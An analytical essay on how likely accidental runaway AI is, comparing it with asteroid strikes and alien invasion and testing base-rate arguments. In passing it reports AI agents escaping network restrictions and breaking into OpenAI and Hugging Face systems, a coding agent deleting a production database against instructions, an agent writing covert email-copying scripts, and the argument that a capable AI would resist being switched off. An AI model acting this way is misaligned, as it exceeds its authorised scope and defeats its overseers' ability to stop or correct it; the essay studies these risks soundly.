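# Is accidental runaway AI astronomically unlikely?

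## What is claimed about runaway AI, and what the words mean

Runaway AI is an AI system that keeps acting, spreading or gaining capability when its developers would want to stop it but no longer can. Estimates of how likely this is to happen by accident vary widely. Omaar (2023), in *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse Is As Preposterous As Preparing for an Alien Invasion*, equates the danger with that of hostile aliens, and other writers compare it to a giant asteroid strike. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, considers an AI takeover about as likely as not if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

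Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the worry about runaway AI in the early decades of computing. Today's estimates of its likelihood often can't be compared, because they are estimates of different things.

### Accident, misuse and loss of control

An outcome is accidental if no human intended it. In misuse, by contrast, a person directs the harm, as when a criminal has a chatbot write malware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, separates malicious use from malfunction in much the same way and classes loss of control as a malfunction. It adds that someone might deliberately build or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that less human control would be good. That would be misuse, so it falls outside the question of accidental runaway.

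Some real cases are close to the border between accidental and deliberate. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes how the agents got past network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. People had asked the agents to hack something, but not to hack Hugging Face, so the episode counts as an accident.

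The usual explanation for such accidents is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The system need not be malicious. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. In a report for the research organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary malfunctions could also cause such accidents in a system with enough access and authority, and that completely solving misalignment would therefore still leave some risk.

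Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If a program escapes its developer's control but the owner of the data centre can shut it down the same afternoon, the program has run away, but there has been no loss of control in this sense. Runaway AI belongs to the active kind of loss of control, which requires a system that is able to undermine human control, tends to do so, and has enough access to succeed. There is also a passive kind, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they stop exercising control. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) note in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that this could take years.

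Other bodies draw the line much lower. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) uses the term for any case in which people can no longer count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, hold it back or switch it off, and on that definition the loss need not last. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses similar terms. Stix and colleagues work through an example: a coding agent wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Under the European wording that is arguably a loss of control. Under the wording of the International AI Safety Report it is not, because people regained control easily. (Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also co-chairs the UN panel, so the two usages do not even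 belong to separate camps.)

What counts as having already happened depends on which sense is used. The Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as telling a conference in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" are under way. His example was the OpenAI agents, which had taken over a large part of the company's computing infrastructure. He is right in the broad sense, but the episode does not qualify in the strict sense because OpenAI stopped the agents.

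### Three outcomes

Much confusion goes away if one keeps three events apart and gives each its own probability.

- A **boundary violation** is an action by an AI agent outside its authorised scope. It may be as small as opening a file that the agent had no permission to open, and people can often undo it.
- **Irreversible loss of control** is loss of control in the strict sense: nobody can bring the systems back, or only at extreme cost.
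- **Human extinction** is the death of everyone.

Stix and colleagues derived a similar scale of severity from the literature. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one official definition of loss of control, and could put a price on the outcome of only 12. The mildest class, "deviation", ends at about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold they took from a US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. The next class is "bounded" loss of control, which people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is reserved for maximal and permanent events such as extinction, and four of the 12 scenarios end there. The scheme leaves out human disempowerment, meaning a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything, because they found that outcome too uncertain to price. Yet that outcome is central to what Christiano fears. He defines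 an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth in the way that humans do now, and a person who tried to stop them would fail. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his estimate does not require that everyone does.

The three events are also ordered. On the active route, a system can hardly escape everyone's control without first overstepping some boundary, and it could hardly wipe out humanity by accident while people were still able to stop it. So the probabilities can only fall from one event to the next. Boundary violations have already happened, which makes their probability one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of their leading to an irreversible loss of control this century is one in a thousand, and that one such loss in a thousand would end in extinction. The chance of extinction is then

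1 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = one in a million.

Someone who accepts those numbers can read about AI agents breaking into companies every week and still, without contradiction, think extinction is extremely unlikely. If both numbers were one in ten, the result would be one in a hundred.

Incidents alone do not settle which numbers to use. *AI会否失控毁灭人类？*, an article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, argues that a single intrusion such as the Hugging Face break-in is far from a state in which humans can never regain control, and that a threat to human survival would take damage that is wider still and harder to stop. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) treats behaviour that undermines control as an early warning of loss of control, and so as a reason to raise the later numbers somewhat.

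Some of the public disagreement disappears once these outcomes are distinguished. Omaar's comparison with aliens is about extinction, and she gives no number. The AI researcher Andrew Ng writes in *Existential Risk I Don't Get It* that he does not understand how AI could lead to human extinction. That view is compatible with any number of AI agents exceeding their instructions, so he and Russell could both be right. But Omaar does disagree about extinction with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky, quoted in Skeptic magazine, expects literally everyone to die if somebody builds superhuman AI under anything like present conditions.

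Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on which outcome is being forecast, even when the forecasters are the same. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with two groups, subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-term geopolitical questions. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives the median estimates. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2%. For extinction, the medians were 3% and 0.4%, a quarter and a fifth as high, although the lesser catastrophe would itself be unprecedented.

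### What a probability has to specify

A figure such as "10%" is a claim only if it is given with an outcome, a period, and the assumptions behind it. The most important assumption to state is whether the figure is conditional on somebody building very capable AI.

Public statements tend to leave one of these out. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, wrote that people who develop AI sincerely believe it could destroy humanity before the end of 2030. His statement includes an outcome and a date but no number. Christiano's coin-flip estimate includes a number, an outcome and a condition (development along the fastest path), but no date. He also calls the risk of a takeover within three years high, which includes a date but no number.

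The condition is the easiest of these to overlook. If one ignores the chance of a takeover by weaker systems, then

P(takeover) = P(someone builds very capable AI) × P(takeover, given that they do).

A person who thinks such AI has a one-in-ten chance of being built this century, and a one-in-two chance of taking over if it is, arrives at an overall risk of 5%. The formula also works in reverse. Someone who thinks very capable AI is as likely as not to arrive this century, and who puts the overall risk at one in a million, has to believe that the risk once the AI exists is about two in a million. A sceptic can therefore either doubt that the technology is coming, or expect it and be almost certain that people will keep it under control. Evidence that AI is advancing quickly weakens the first position and barely affects the second. This distinction doesn't arise for asteroids, because their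 arrival does not depend on what anyone builds. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* separates external threats like these from the ones that humans create.

"Astronomically unlikely" needs a number as well: about one in a million per century, or less. Since low estimates often come as a risk per year, a conversion helps. Take one in 100 million per year, or 10⁻⁸, a level that the lowest guesses about extinction reach. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − 10⁻⁸, and the chance of getting through a hundred years is that number multiplied by itself a hundred times. The chance that the event happens at some point in the century is therefore

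1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 100 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁶,

which is one in a million. Multiplying by a hundred works here only because the risk is tiny. A risk of 1% per year comes to about 63% over a century. The calculation also assumes that every year is equally dangerous, which is fair for asteroids and poor for AI, where the systems change from year to year and most of a century's risk might fall within a single decade.

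On this scale, the typical superforecaster's estimate is far above the astronomical range. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives their median for extinction by 2100 more exactly, as 0.38%. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, that is about one in 20,000 per year, or roughly half a percent per century, which is about 5,000 times the threshold. A few superforecasters may have been below the threshold, because the lowest quarter gave answers too close to zero to read off the graph.

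The value of these figures depends on what they are based on. Everyday risk estimates mostly come from counting past cases. A base rate is how often an event has occurred among comparable past cases, and a reference class is the set of cases one decides to count. In an example from AI as Normal Technology, an insurer predicts a driver's accidents from those of other drivers in the same city, and can narrow the class by age or type of car. It is doubtful that any reference class fits AI takeover or extinction, and AI as Normal Technology and Christiano both say that none does. The essay concludes that governments should not base policy on such probabilities, while Christiano grants that his number is a subjective opinion but still wants immediate action.

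### Which systems are meant

The systems at issue are AI agents, which are programs built around a large AI model that carry out multi-step tasks by running code and operating other software. Casper and Mindermann write that agents, unlike earlier generative AI, can act directly on the systems they connect to. By late 2026 agents do a good deal of the work at the companies that make them. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites Anthropic's figure that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May, and relays accounts that some unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones. Fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their successors without people, has not happened yet. Agents can also behave in ways that their makers struggle to explain. In November OpenAI disclosed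 that one had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems lacked the abilities that a loss of control would require, in particular the ability to work alone for long stretches. They made that judgement before the Hugging Face break-in, and said at the time that the relevant abilities were improving quickly.

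## Comparisons with alien invasion and asteroid impact

Omaar's June 2023 article was a reply to a one-sentence statement that several AI executives and researchers had signed that week. They wanted the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. She thinks they gave no evidence for the danger and did not explain how it would come about. But she admits that they are hard to refute outright, since something can be possible without being probable. So she applies their reasoning to something else instead of trying to disprove their conclusion.

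Omaar's example is an alien invasion. Many astronomers think intelligent life may well exist elsewhere, because there are billions of galaxies, each with perhaps billions of stars, and because they have already found thousands of planets around other stars. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned that advanced aliens might live as nomads and conquer whatever planets they could reach. Yet no government limits space exploration for fear of meeting a hostile species, and no world leader wants to give defences against aliens the same priority as defences against pandemics. Omaar thinks they are right, and that governments should likewise refuse to slow AI down.

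The comparison with alien invasion is a counterexample to the rule that governments should rank a danger with pandemics if experts think it could happen and would end humanity. Alien invasion meets both conditions, but almost nobody wants to rank it with pandemics, so the rule is wrong. This is a fair objection to anyone who defends an AI policy merely by citing eminent signatories. It doesn't show that runaway AI is improbable, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. To show that, Omaar would need a reason to think the two dangers are about equally likely, and she gives no probability for either.

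In 2023, Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, compared the chance of an AI catastrophe to that of a large asteroid strike. He considered it above zero but too low to shape policy, partly because he doubts that intelligence alone is enough to give a machine much power over the world. He did not estimate the probability.

Russell's 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* quotes Andrew Ng as likening the worry to one about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". The comparison is mostly about timing, since Mars could become overcrowded one day, but not until people live there. Russell disagrees that a distant danger can wait. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he writes, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a defence, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take to develop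 one.

### Putting numbers on asteroids and aliens

*Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations* (Caballero, 2022) cites two asteroid impact rates from NASA's Center for Near Earth Object Studies. An asteroid ten kilometres across, the size of the one that killed off the dinosaurs, hits Earth about once in 100 million years. An asteroid one kilometre across hits about once in 100,000 years and would kill nearly two billion people.

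The chance of an impact per century is one in a million for an asteroid like the dinosaur-killer and one in a thousand for a one-kilometre asteroid. The first probability is exactly at the threshold for "astronomically unlikely", and the second is a thousand times too high. Someone who calls runaway AI "about as likely as an asteroid strike" could mean either probability.

The smaller asteroid is the better comparison for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, one of the outcomes in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Its chance of hitting Earth in the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is 78 in 100,000, or about 0.08%. The superforecasters' median estimate for the AI catastrophe was 2%, about 25 times as high. They may be wrong, but they clearly do not share Kelly's view that the two risks belong in the same category.

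The policy half of Kelly's comparison is also doubtful, because governments do act on asteroids. Caballero mentions NASA's DART mission, which tried to deflect an asteroid only 160 metres across. Kelly's comparison and Omaar's therefore lead to different policies. A government that treated AI like alien invasion would do nothing, while one that treated it like asteroids would at least fund monitoring and test a defence.

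The risk of alien invasion is harder to estimate, because nobody has ever observed aliens. Caballero tried to estimate it to find out whether it is safe to send radio messages to planets that might have life. He proposed comparing it with the risk of an asteroid impact. He argued that if the risk of provoking an invasion is no greater than that of natural catastrophes people already live with, the benefits of contact could outweigh it.

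He starts from human behaviour, counting 51 countries that invaded another between 1915 and 2022. For each country, he multiplies its share of all the invasions by its share of the world's military spending. He then adds up the results and divides by 195, the number of countries. This gives 0.026%, or 0.028% at the upper end of his error range. He treats the higher figure as the chance that humanity would invade an inhabited planet if it could get there.

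He then adjusts for progress. Over the past 50 years invasions have become rarer by about 1.15% a year, while the world's energy use has grown by 2.24% a year. At that rate humanity will need about 260 years to reach the energy use that he associates with travel to nearby stars. If invasions go on declining for all that time, the chance falls to

0.028% × (1 − 0.0115)²⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0014%.

Caballero uses 15,785 as the number of civilizations in the galaxy, the upper end of a published estimate. Multiplying that by 0.0014% gives 0.22 hostile civilizations in the galaxy. He divides this by at least 40 billion habitable planets to get the chance that any one planet we message is home to a hostile civilization, and gives the result as 5.52 × 10⁻⁸ %. The yearly chance of a dinosaur-killing asteroid is 10⁻⁶ %. Caballero describes the invasion risk as around two orders of magnitude lower, which would be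 a factor of a hundred. By his calculation, sending 18 messages would raise the risk to that of the dinosaur-killing asteroid, and sending 18,000 would raise it to that of the one-kilometre asteroid.

The arithmetic is wrong. Dividing 10⁻⁶ by 5.52 × 10⁻⁸ gives 18, only slightly more than one order of magnitude. Dividing 0.22 by 40 billion gives 5.5 × 10⁻¹², or 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ %, which is a hundred times smaller than the printed result. He seems to have multiplied two percentages and forgotten to divide by 100. With his inputs, the invasion risk is about 1,800 times lower than the asteroid risk, and the two limits should be about 1,800 and 1.8 million messages.

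Caballero's method has worse problems than the slip. It uses each country's share of all invasions, which doesn't measure how often countries invade. If every country had invaded twice as often since 1915, the shares would be the same, and so would the 0.026%. About two thirds of that figure comes from the United States, mainly because it accounts for 38% of the world's military spending. Assuming that invasions will keep declining for 260 years lowers the estimate twentyfold, from more than four hostile civilizations in the galaxy to 0.22. He also compares a chance per message with a chance per year, which makes sense only if people send one message a year.

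The table gives each risk per century. The figure for alien invasion assumes one message a year. The last row is the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by AI, spread evenly over time.

| Event | Chance per century |
|---|---|
| A one-kilometre asteroid hits Earth | 1 in 1,000 |
| A ten-kilometre asteroid hits Earth | 1 in 1 million |
| A messaged planet has a hostile civilization, as Caballero prints it | 1 in 18 million |
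| The same, recalculated from his inputs | 1 in 1.8 billion |
| AI causes human extinction (superforecasters' median) | about 1 in 200 |

The two rows on aliens cover only those we invite. Hawking's nomads would come uninvited, and Caballero has no estimate for that. So anyone who says runaway AI is as likely as alien invasion is comparing one unknown probability with another. The comparison feels informative because most people are sure that aliens will not invade, though they could not put a number on their confidence.

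There are also qualitative arguments that aliens would leave us alone. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, draws on the history of nuclear deterrence (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction). A civilization that can cross interstellar space must be able to live for very long periods on what it carries and recycles, so it has little need to raid inhabited planets, and asteroid belts and gas giants may be better sources of material. If some civilization were stripping whole star systems as it spread, we would probably have seen signs of it. A civilization might still attack out of fear, to destroy us before we become dangerous. Korhonen thinks this would be a poor gamble, because the attacker could never be certain of destroying everyone able to retaliate, and any survivors would become the enemy it had feared.

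Few of these reasons carry over to AI. An AI system runs on Earth, so it would have no interstellar distance to cross. It uses electricity and land that people also use, and Omaar herself lists competition for land and energy among the signatories' fears. Deterrence might carry over in part, if an AI system had something to lose and knew that people could take it away. But Korhonen expressly excludes attacks caused by carelessness or accident, and the dispute over runaway AI is about accidents. So even if he is right that aliens are unlikely to attack, a sceptic about AI cannot simply apply his conclusion to AI.

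### Aliens that are already on their way

People who worry about AI also use alien comparisons. TIME's *Stuart Russell* recounts a scenario from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, in which a superior alien civilization emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Humanity sends an automatic reply that it is out of the office and will respond when it gets back. Russell is criticizing complacency. Most people would regard the aliens' email as the most important news in history, and he thinks AI researchers are in effect sending it.

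The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* replies to the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, just as people could not foresee those of the printing press, that extinction by AI is one distant possibility among many, and that we should press ahead. Alexander thinks this amounts to saying that the outcome is completely uncertain and will therefore be fine. In his counterexample, astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, he says, but they would not conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

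He also uses the alien ship to illustrate a subtler mistake, which is treating every outcome one can list as equally likely. The aliens might want to share their technology, buy uranium, or convert us to their religion; they might be long dead; or they might kill everyone. If someone listed a hundred outcomes and gave each the same probability, the chance that the aliens kill everyone would be 1%, and adding another hundred harmless outcomes would halve it. A person who reasons that extinction is unlikely because it is only one of countless ways AI could turn out makes the same mistake.

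One of Cowen's points does count against the comparison with a hundred-mile starship, though, because the starship is a very easy story to tell. He thinks stories of destruction are easy to tell, while the ways in which things hold together are hard to describe, so people get gloomier the longer they talk about the future.

In a 2025 post called *Y'all are over-complicating these AI-risk arguments*, the blogger Dynomight gave a deliberately undramatic version of the alien comparison. Dynomight imagined thirty aliens on their way to Earth, with no other ships coming. They have no better technology than we have and do not breed much faster, but each has an IQ of 300. (No test could measure an IQ more than 13 standard deviations above the human average, so the figure just means "far cleverer than anyone who has ever lived".) Dynomight then added that AI of that kind could plausibly arrive within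 a few decades. Anyone who thinks AI carries no risk at all must either deny this or maintain that the aliens would definitely pose no danger.

In a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, copied by frontpage, one reader could not see how thirty aliens without a technological lead could end civilization. Another replied that within ten years the aliens would be running a computer company and beating its competitors with chips of their own design. A reader elsewhere expected the first two centuries to go well but thought the danger would grow as the alien population neared 100,000.

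In a reply to readers, the blogger Dynomight explained that the argument was meant to be the version with the fewest assumptions, and so the hardest to dispute, but not necessarily the most likely. The aliens breed slowly, even though a computer program can be copied, because some people would object that AI needs too much computing power to multiply fast. Dynomight thinks the risk is quite large but accepts that the argument does not imply this, and that settling any policy would also require comparing risks and benefits. The argument supports only the conclusion that the risk is above zero, which Kelly already grants.

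### Whether to take the arrival as given

The comparisons by Russell, Alexander and Dynomight sound more alarming than Omaar's mostly because they assume that aliens are coming, while Omaar's starts with aliens who may not exist. As with AI, the overall risk is the chance that aliens arrive multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if they do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an alien fleet has a one in 100 million chance of reaching Earth this century and, if it arrives, a one in ten chance of destroying us. The overall risk is one in a billion, which governments can ignore. If a telescope then detects the fleet on its way here, its arrival becomes almost certain and the overall risk rises to nearly one in ten, although nothing about the aliens has changed. It is therefore reasonable to agree with Omaar about aliens today and with Alexander about aliens after the sighting.

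In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter dismissed the thirty aliens, saying that present-day AI is only "a fancy guessing algorithm". Another reader made the same distinction for AI, replying that people keep mixing up two conversations, one about how capable AI will become and one about what would happen if it did. The commenter's objection is about the first question, while Dynomight's aliens are about the second.

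Russell's reply to Ng bears on whether AI is closer to the alien fleet that nobody has seen or the one visible through a telescope. Ng's Mars comparison is appealing partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there. But people are trying to build very capable AI, and are spending enormous scientific and technical resources on it. Russell thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what anyone would breathe, eat or drink there.

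He is right about the arrival. An asteroid's chance of hitting Earth depends on orbits, and the chance of an alien fleet turning up depends on whether aliens exist. AI would arrive because companies are building it, with budgets and deadlines. They may fail, and it is reasonable to think that the AI in Dynomight's post is a long way off. But the rarity of asteroid impacts and alien invasions doesn't justify putting the chance of its arrival at one in 100 million. AI agents did break into Hugging Face in 2026, though they were far less capable than Russell's aliens.

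Arrival is also something that can happen many times, which is where Caballero's messages turn out to be useful. His risk grows with every message that people send. The risk from AI might grow in the same way with every system that people build. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each new top-of-the-range model has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping control for good, and that companies produce fifty such models a year. In a century they produce 5,000, and the chance that at least one of them escapes is

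1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5%.

A risk that looks astronomically small for a single model adds up to one in 200 over the century. This calculation assumes that every model is equally risky and that one model's behaviour doesn't affect the next one's, and neither will be true. The total will be lower if developers learn from each near miss, and higher if each generation is harder to control than the last.

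### What makers can do that astronomers cannot

The comparison with an approaching starship is misleading in the other direction. Developers can, to some extent, inspect an AI system before release, choose what it wants and change it, which nobody could do with an alien fleet before it landed. They pick the material the system learns from, test it, keep records of what it does and decide which other systems it can reach. They can also cut the power, an option people facing a starship would not have, and OpenAI did stop the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. How reliably developers can stop their systems is a separate question.

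Russell argues that a superintelligent machine would anticipate being switched off and take steps to prevent it, because it could not achieve its objective once it was off. He complains that sceptics have never explained why such a machine would necessarily stay under human control. That demand is too strong for sceptics who merely think the risk is modest, but about right for those who expect such a machine and still think the risk is astronomically small.

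The starship is also dangerous for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Korhonen calculates that one tonne of spacecraft at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, roughly half his figure for all the world's nuclear weapons. Any ship fast enough to reach us from another star in a reasonable time therefore carries enough energy to be used as a weapon, whatever its crew intends. Some of the fear that Alexander's example produces comes from this energy, which a program in a data centre lacks. Dynomight's aliens, who bring only their minds, are a fairer comparison.

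The aliens in these stories also arrive all at once, whereas AI has developed gradually, with each system somewhat more capable than the last. People have had years to see how earlier systems go wrong, which helps as long as later ones fail in similar ways.

The risk from AI is hard to compare with the risk from asteroids. Astronomers can work out how often asteroids hit Earth without considering people, and then estimate separately how much a deflection programme would help. This doesn't work for AI, because without people there would be no AI and so no risk. It is also hard to leave out only the safety work, because a company that wants to sell an AI system also wants it to follow instructions, so some of the safety work is part of making the product. Any estimate of the probability of runaway AI therefore includes a guess about what developers and governments will do. If a low estimate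 leads them to take fewer precautions, the risk may rise above that estimate.

Developers' control over the AI they build probably makes it less dangerous than aliens of equal ability. It also weakens Omaar's conclusion about policy. One reason governments do nothing about alien invasion is that they can do hardly anything useful. If they could influence what the crew of an approaching ship wanted, they would surely spend a great deal on it, even if they thought the crew was probably friendly. How much attention a danger deserves depends partly on what the attention would achieve, which can differ completely between two equally unlikely dangers.

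### What an analogy can establish

Comparisons like these are useful as counterexamples to general rules. Omaar's alien comparison shows that a danger isn't necessarily a global priority because experts fear it, and Alexander's starship comparison shows that people can't assume an outcome will be fine because nobody can predict it. These points don't conflict, and a person can accept both and still have no idea how likely runaway AI is.

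The probability of one event can be used to estimate the probability of another only if the first probability is known and the same factors make both events likely or unlikely. Asteroid impacts have a known rate, but it depends on the number of rocks that cross Earth's orbit, which has no bearing on AI. Alien invasion has no known rate, and Korhonen's reasons for expecting it to be rare are mostly about distance and resources that are easier to get elsewhere.

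The alarming comparisons don't establish a probability either. Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, but he does not get that figure from the alien starship, and he admits that he would not know which base rate to use for one. Even if everyone agreed that the ship was terrifying, that could mean a 5% chance of disaster or a 95% chance, and a person who had never heard of AI would be equally unable to say which.

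The starship example changes what the sceptic has to argue. Omaar can be relaxed about aliens without having any view about what they would do here, because their arrival is so improbable. But a sceptic who expects companies to build very capable AI needs a view about what that AI would do, and a comparison with an invasion that never starts cannot provide one.

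## Base rates from history and from other species

The simplest argument that runaway AI is very unlikely is that something that has never happened must have a rate close to zero. Humans have survived for about 200,000 years, and no AI system has ever permanently escaped human control.

A record with no runaways is some evidence that they are astronomically unlikely, but events that are merely rare can also be absent from a record. The strength of the evidence depends on how long the record is and how closely the years it covers resemble the years to come.

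### From one in 200,000 to one in six

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to turn a clean record into a probability. Suppose that every year carries the same unknown probability p of the event, and that someone who has not yet seen the record finds every value of p from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The chance of getting through n years without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high value of p would make a long clean record very surprising, so high values lose credibility as the years go by. The average of p, weighted by the credibility each value has left, is

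∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this the rule of succession. With no record at all it gives one half, and after 98 clean years it gives one in a hundred.

Humans have survived for 200,000 years, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 200,002 chance of extinction next year. Capable AI agents have existed for only about four years. Nobody has irreversibly lost control of one in that time, so the rule gives a 1 in 6 chance that somebody will next year.

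These are different outcomes, but the problem remains when both periods are used to estimate the same one. Neither period contains a human extinction, so a person who wants the chance that AI will cause one next year could apply the same rule to either. The answers differ by a factor of more than 30,000 because of the reference class alone. Nearly all of the 200,000 years passed without any AI, so surviving them is hardly evidence about AI. The other period does contain AI agents, but four years is so short that the answer still mostly reflects the starting assumption. Giving more initial credibility to values of p near 0 and near 1, which is another standard choice, would produce 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 6.

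Counting something other than years, such as runs of AI agents, doesn't make the overall risk astronomically small. For example, if people had run AI agents a billion times without losing control for good, the rule would put the chance of losing it on the next run at about one in a billion. If they then ran agents another billion times over the next year, the chance of losing control for good at least once that year would be about one half.

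Even the class most favourable to the sceptic does not make the event "astronomically unlikely". After n years without the event, the rule puts the probability of at least one occurrence in the next m years at m/(n + m + 1). After 200,000 such years, the probability for the next century is 100 in 200,101, or about one in 2,000, which is 500 times the threshold of one in a million. It would fall to the threshold only after about 100 million years without the event. The risk may still be far lower than one in 2,000, but the sceptic needs some further reason to think so.

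### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

Two hundred thousand years of mostly stone tools and four years of AI agents are both poor reference classes, but there are many others. In 2023 Zachary Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected as many as he could find for superhuman AI. He cites research which found that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it, and he offers his figures only as such a starting point.

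He looked at two outcomes, human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control. For each, he estimated what would happen in the first ten years of superhuman AI, in the first fifty, and eventually. He therefore more or less took the arrival of such AI for granted in his fifty-year figures.

Five of his classes bear on extinction. He usually had several estimates within each class, and he combined them using both the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean. He weighted estimates equally by default, but gave less weight to those that largely repeated one another and occasionally gave more to one if he found the case for it especially strong. Across classes, he gave the most weight to species that met a more capable species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the rest.

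| Reference class | Arithmetic mean, 50 years | Geometric mean, 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Species that met a more capable species | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Products with a serious defect | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| AI systems to date | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| All five, weighted | 3.8% | 0.03% |

About half of all species of megafauna, the very large animals, died out in the millennia after humans arrived. But humans are not the only clever animals, and Freitas-Groff knew of no other species that had caused widespread extinctions. So he divided 50% by eight, the number of great ape species, to get 6.25%, and by 450, the approximate number of primate species, to get 0.11%. He did the same with other measures, such as the 16% of mammal species that may disappear within a century. He also added figures for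 invasive mammals on islands, where each new predator raises a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6%. He considered including extinct human species as a class, since by his count our own species may have wiped out one of about 18, but he found the evidence too unclear to use.

The two means for this class differ by a factor of 13 because the figures behind them are so far apart. Take just the three for megafauna: 50%, 6.25% and 0.11%. Their arithmetic mean is 18.8%, and the 50% supplies nearly all of it. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 3.3%, because in a geometric mean a very small figure pulls down as hard as a large one pulls up. (Freitas-Groff multiplies odds instead of probabilities, which would give 4%.)

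An arithmetic mean seems a better choice here than a geometric mean, because the figures correspond to different pictures of AI. Superhuman AI might be to people what people were to mammoths, or it might be one more clever species that leaves the others alone. Someone who thinks the mammoth picture has a one-in-three chance of being right, and who accepts the 50% risk that goes with it, has to put the overall risk at about 17% or more, however small the risk is on the other pictures. An arithmetic mean combines the figures in this way, though the result is only as reliable as the weights. A geometric mean would be sensible if the figures were rough measurements of a single quantity, each liable to be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

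A single figure close to zero can also pull a geometric mean down to almost nothing. Freitas-Groff's list of known threats includes one such figure, a yearly probability of at most 10⁻⁶⁶⁰ for the collapse of the vacuum of space. To avoid this problem, he replaces zeros with the next smallest value before taking a geometric mean. He leaves the zeros in the arithmetic mean, so the table's geometric mean for AI systems to date is higher than its arithmetic mean, which would be impossible if both used the same figures.

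Bioterrorism has the highest estimated risk of the known threats, at about one in 90,000 per year, assuming deaths from such attacks follow a power law. The estimates for asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and climate change are all below one in a million per year. Freitas-Groff thinks these rates probably understate the risk from AI, because it is hard for an accident to kill everyone, but much less hard for something that pursues goals. However, these threats are on the list because scientists have studied them and found them plausible, while the case for AI as a threat rests more on argument.

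Freitas-Groff applies a close relative of Laplace's rule to earlier inventions. From a list of historic inventions, he picked those for which he could have told a story ending in something like extinction, and none of them ended that way. After n harmless inventions his rule gives 1/(2n + 2), so the nine or so categories he found give 5%, while counting about 80 inventions one by one gives 0.6%. He also worked out how high the true rate could be without making the clean record very surprising. If each new category had a 40% chance of wiping out humanity, we would still have about a 1% chance of surviving nine of them unharmed (0.6⁹ ≈ 0.01), so the record rules out very little. Freitas-Groff regards the 5% as something like an upper limit, since the rule starts from even odds and ignores everything else we know.

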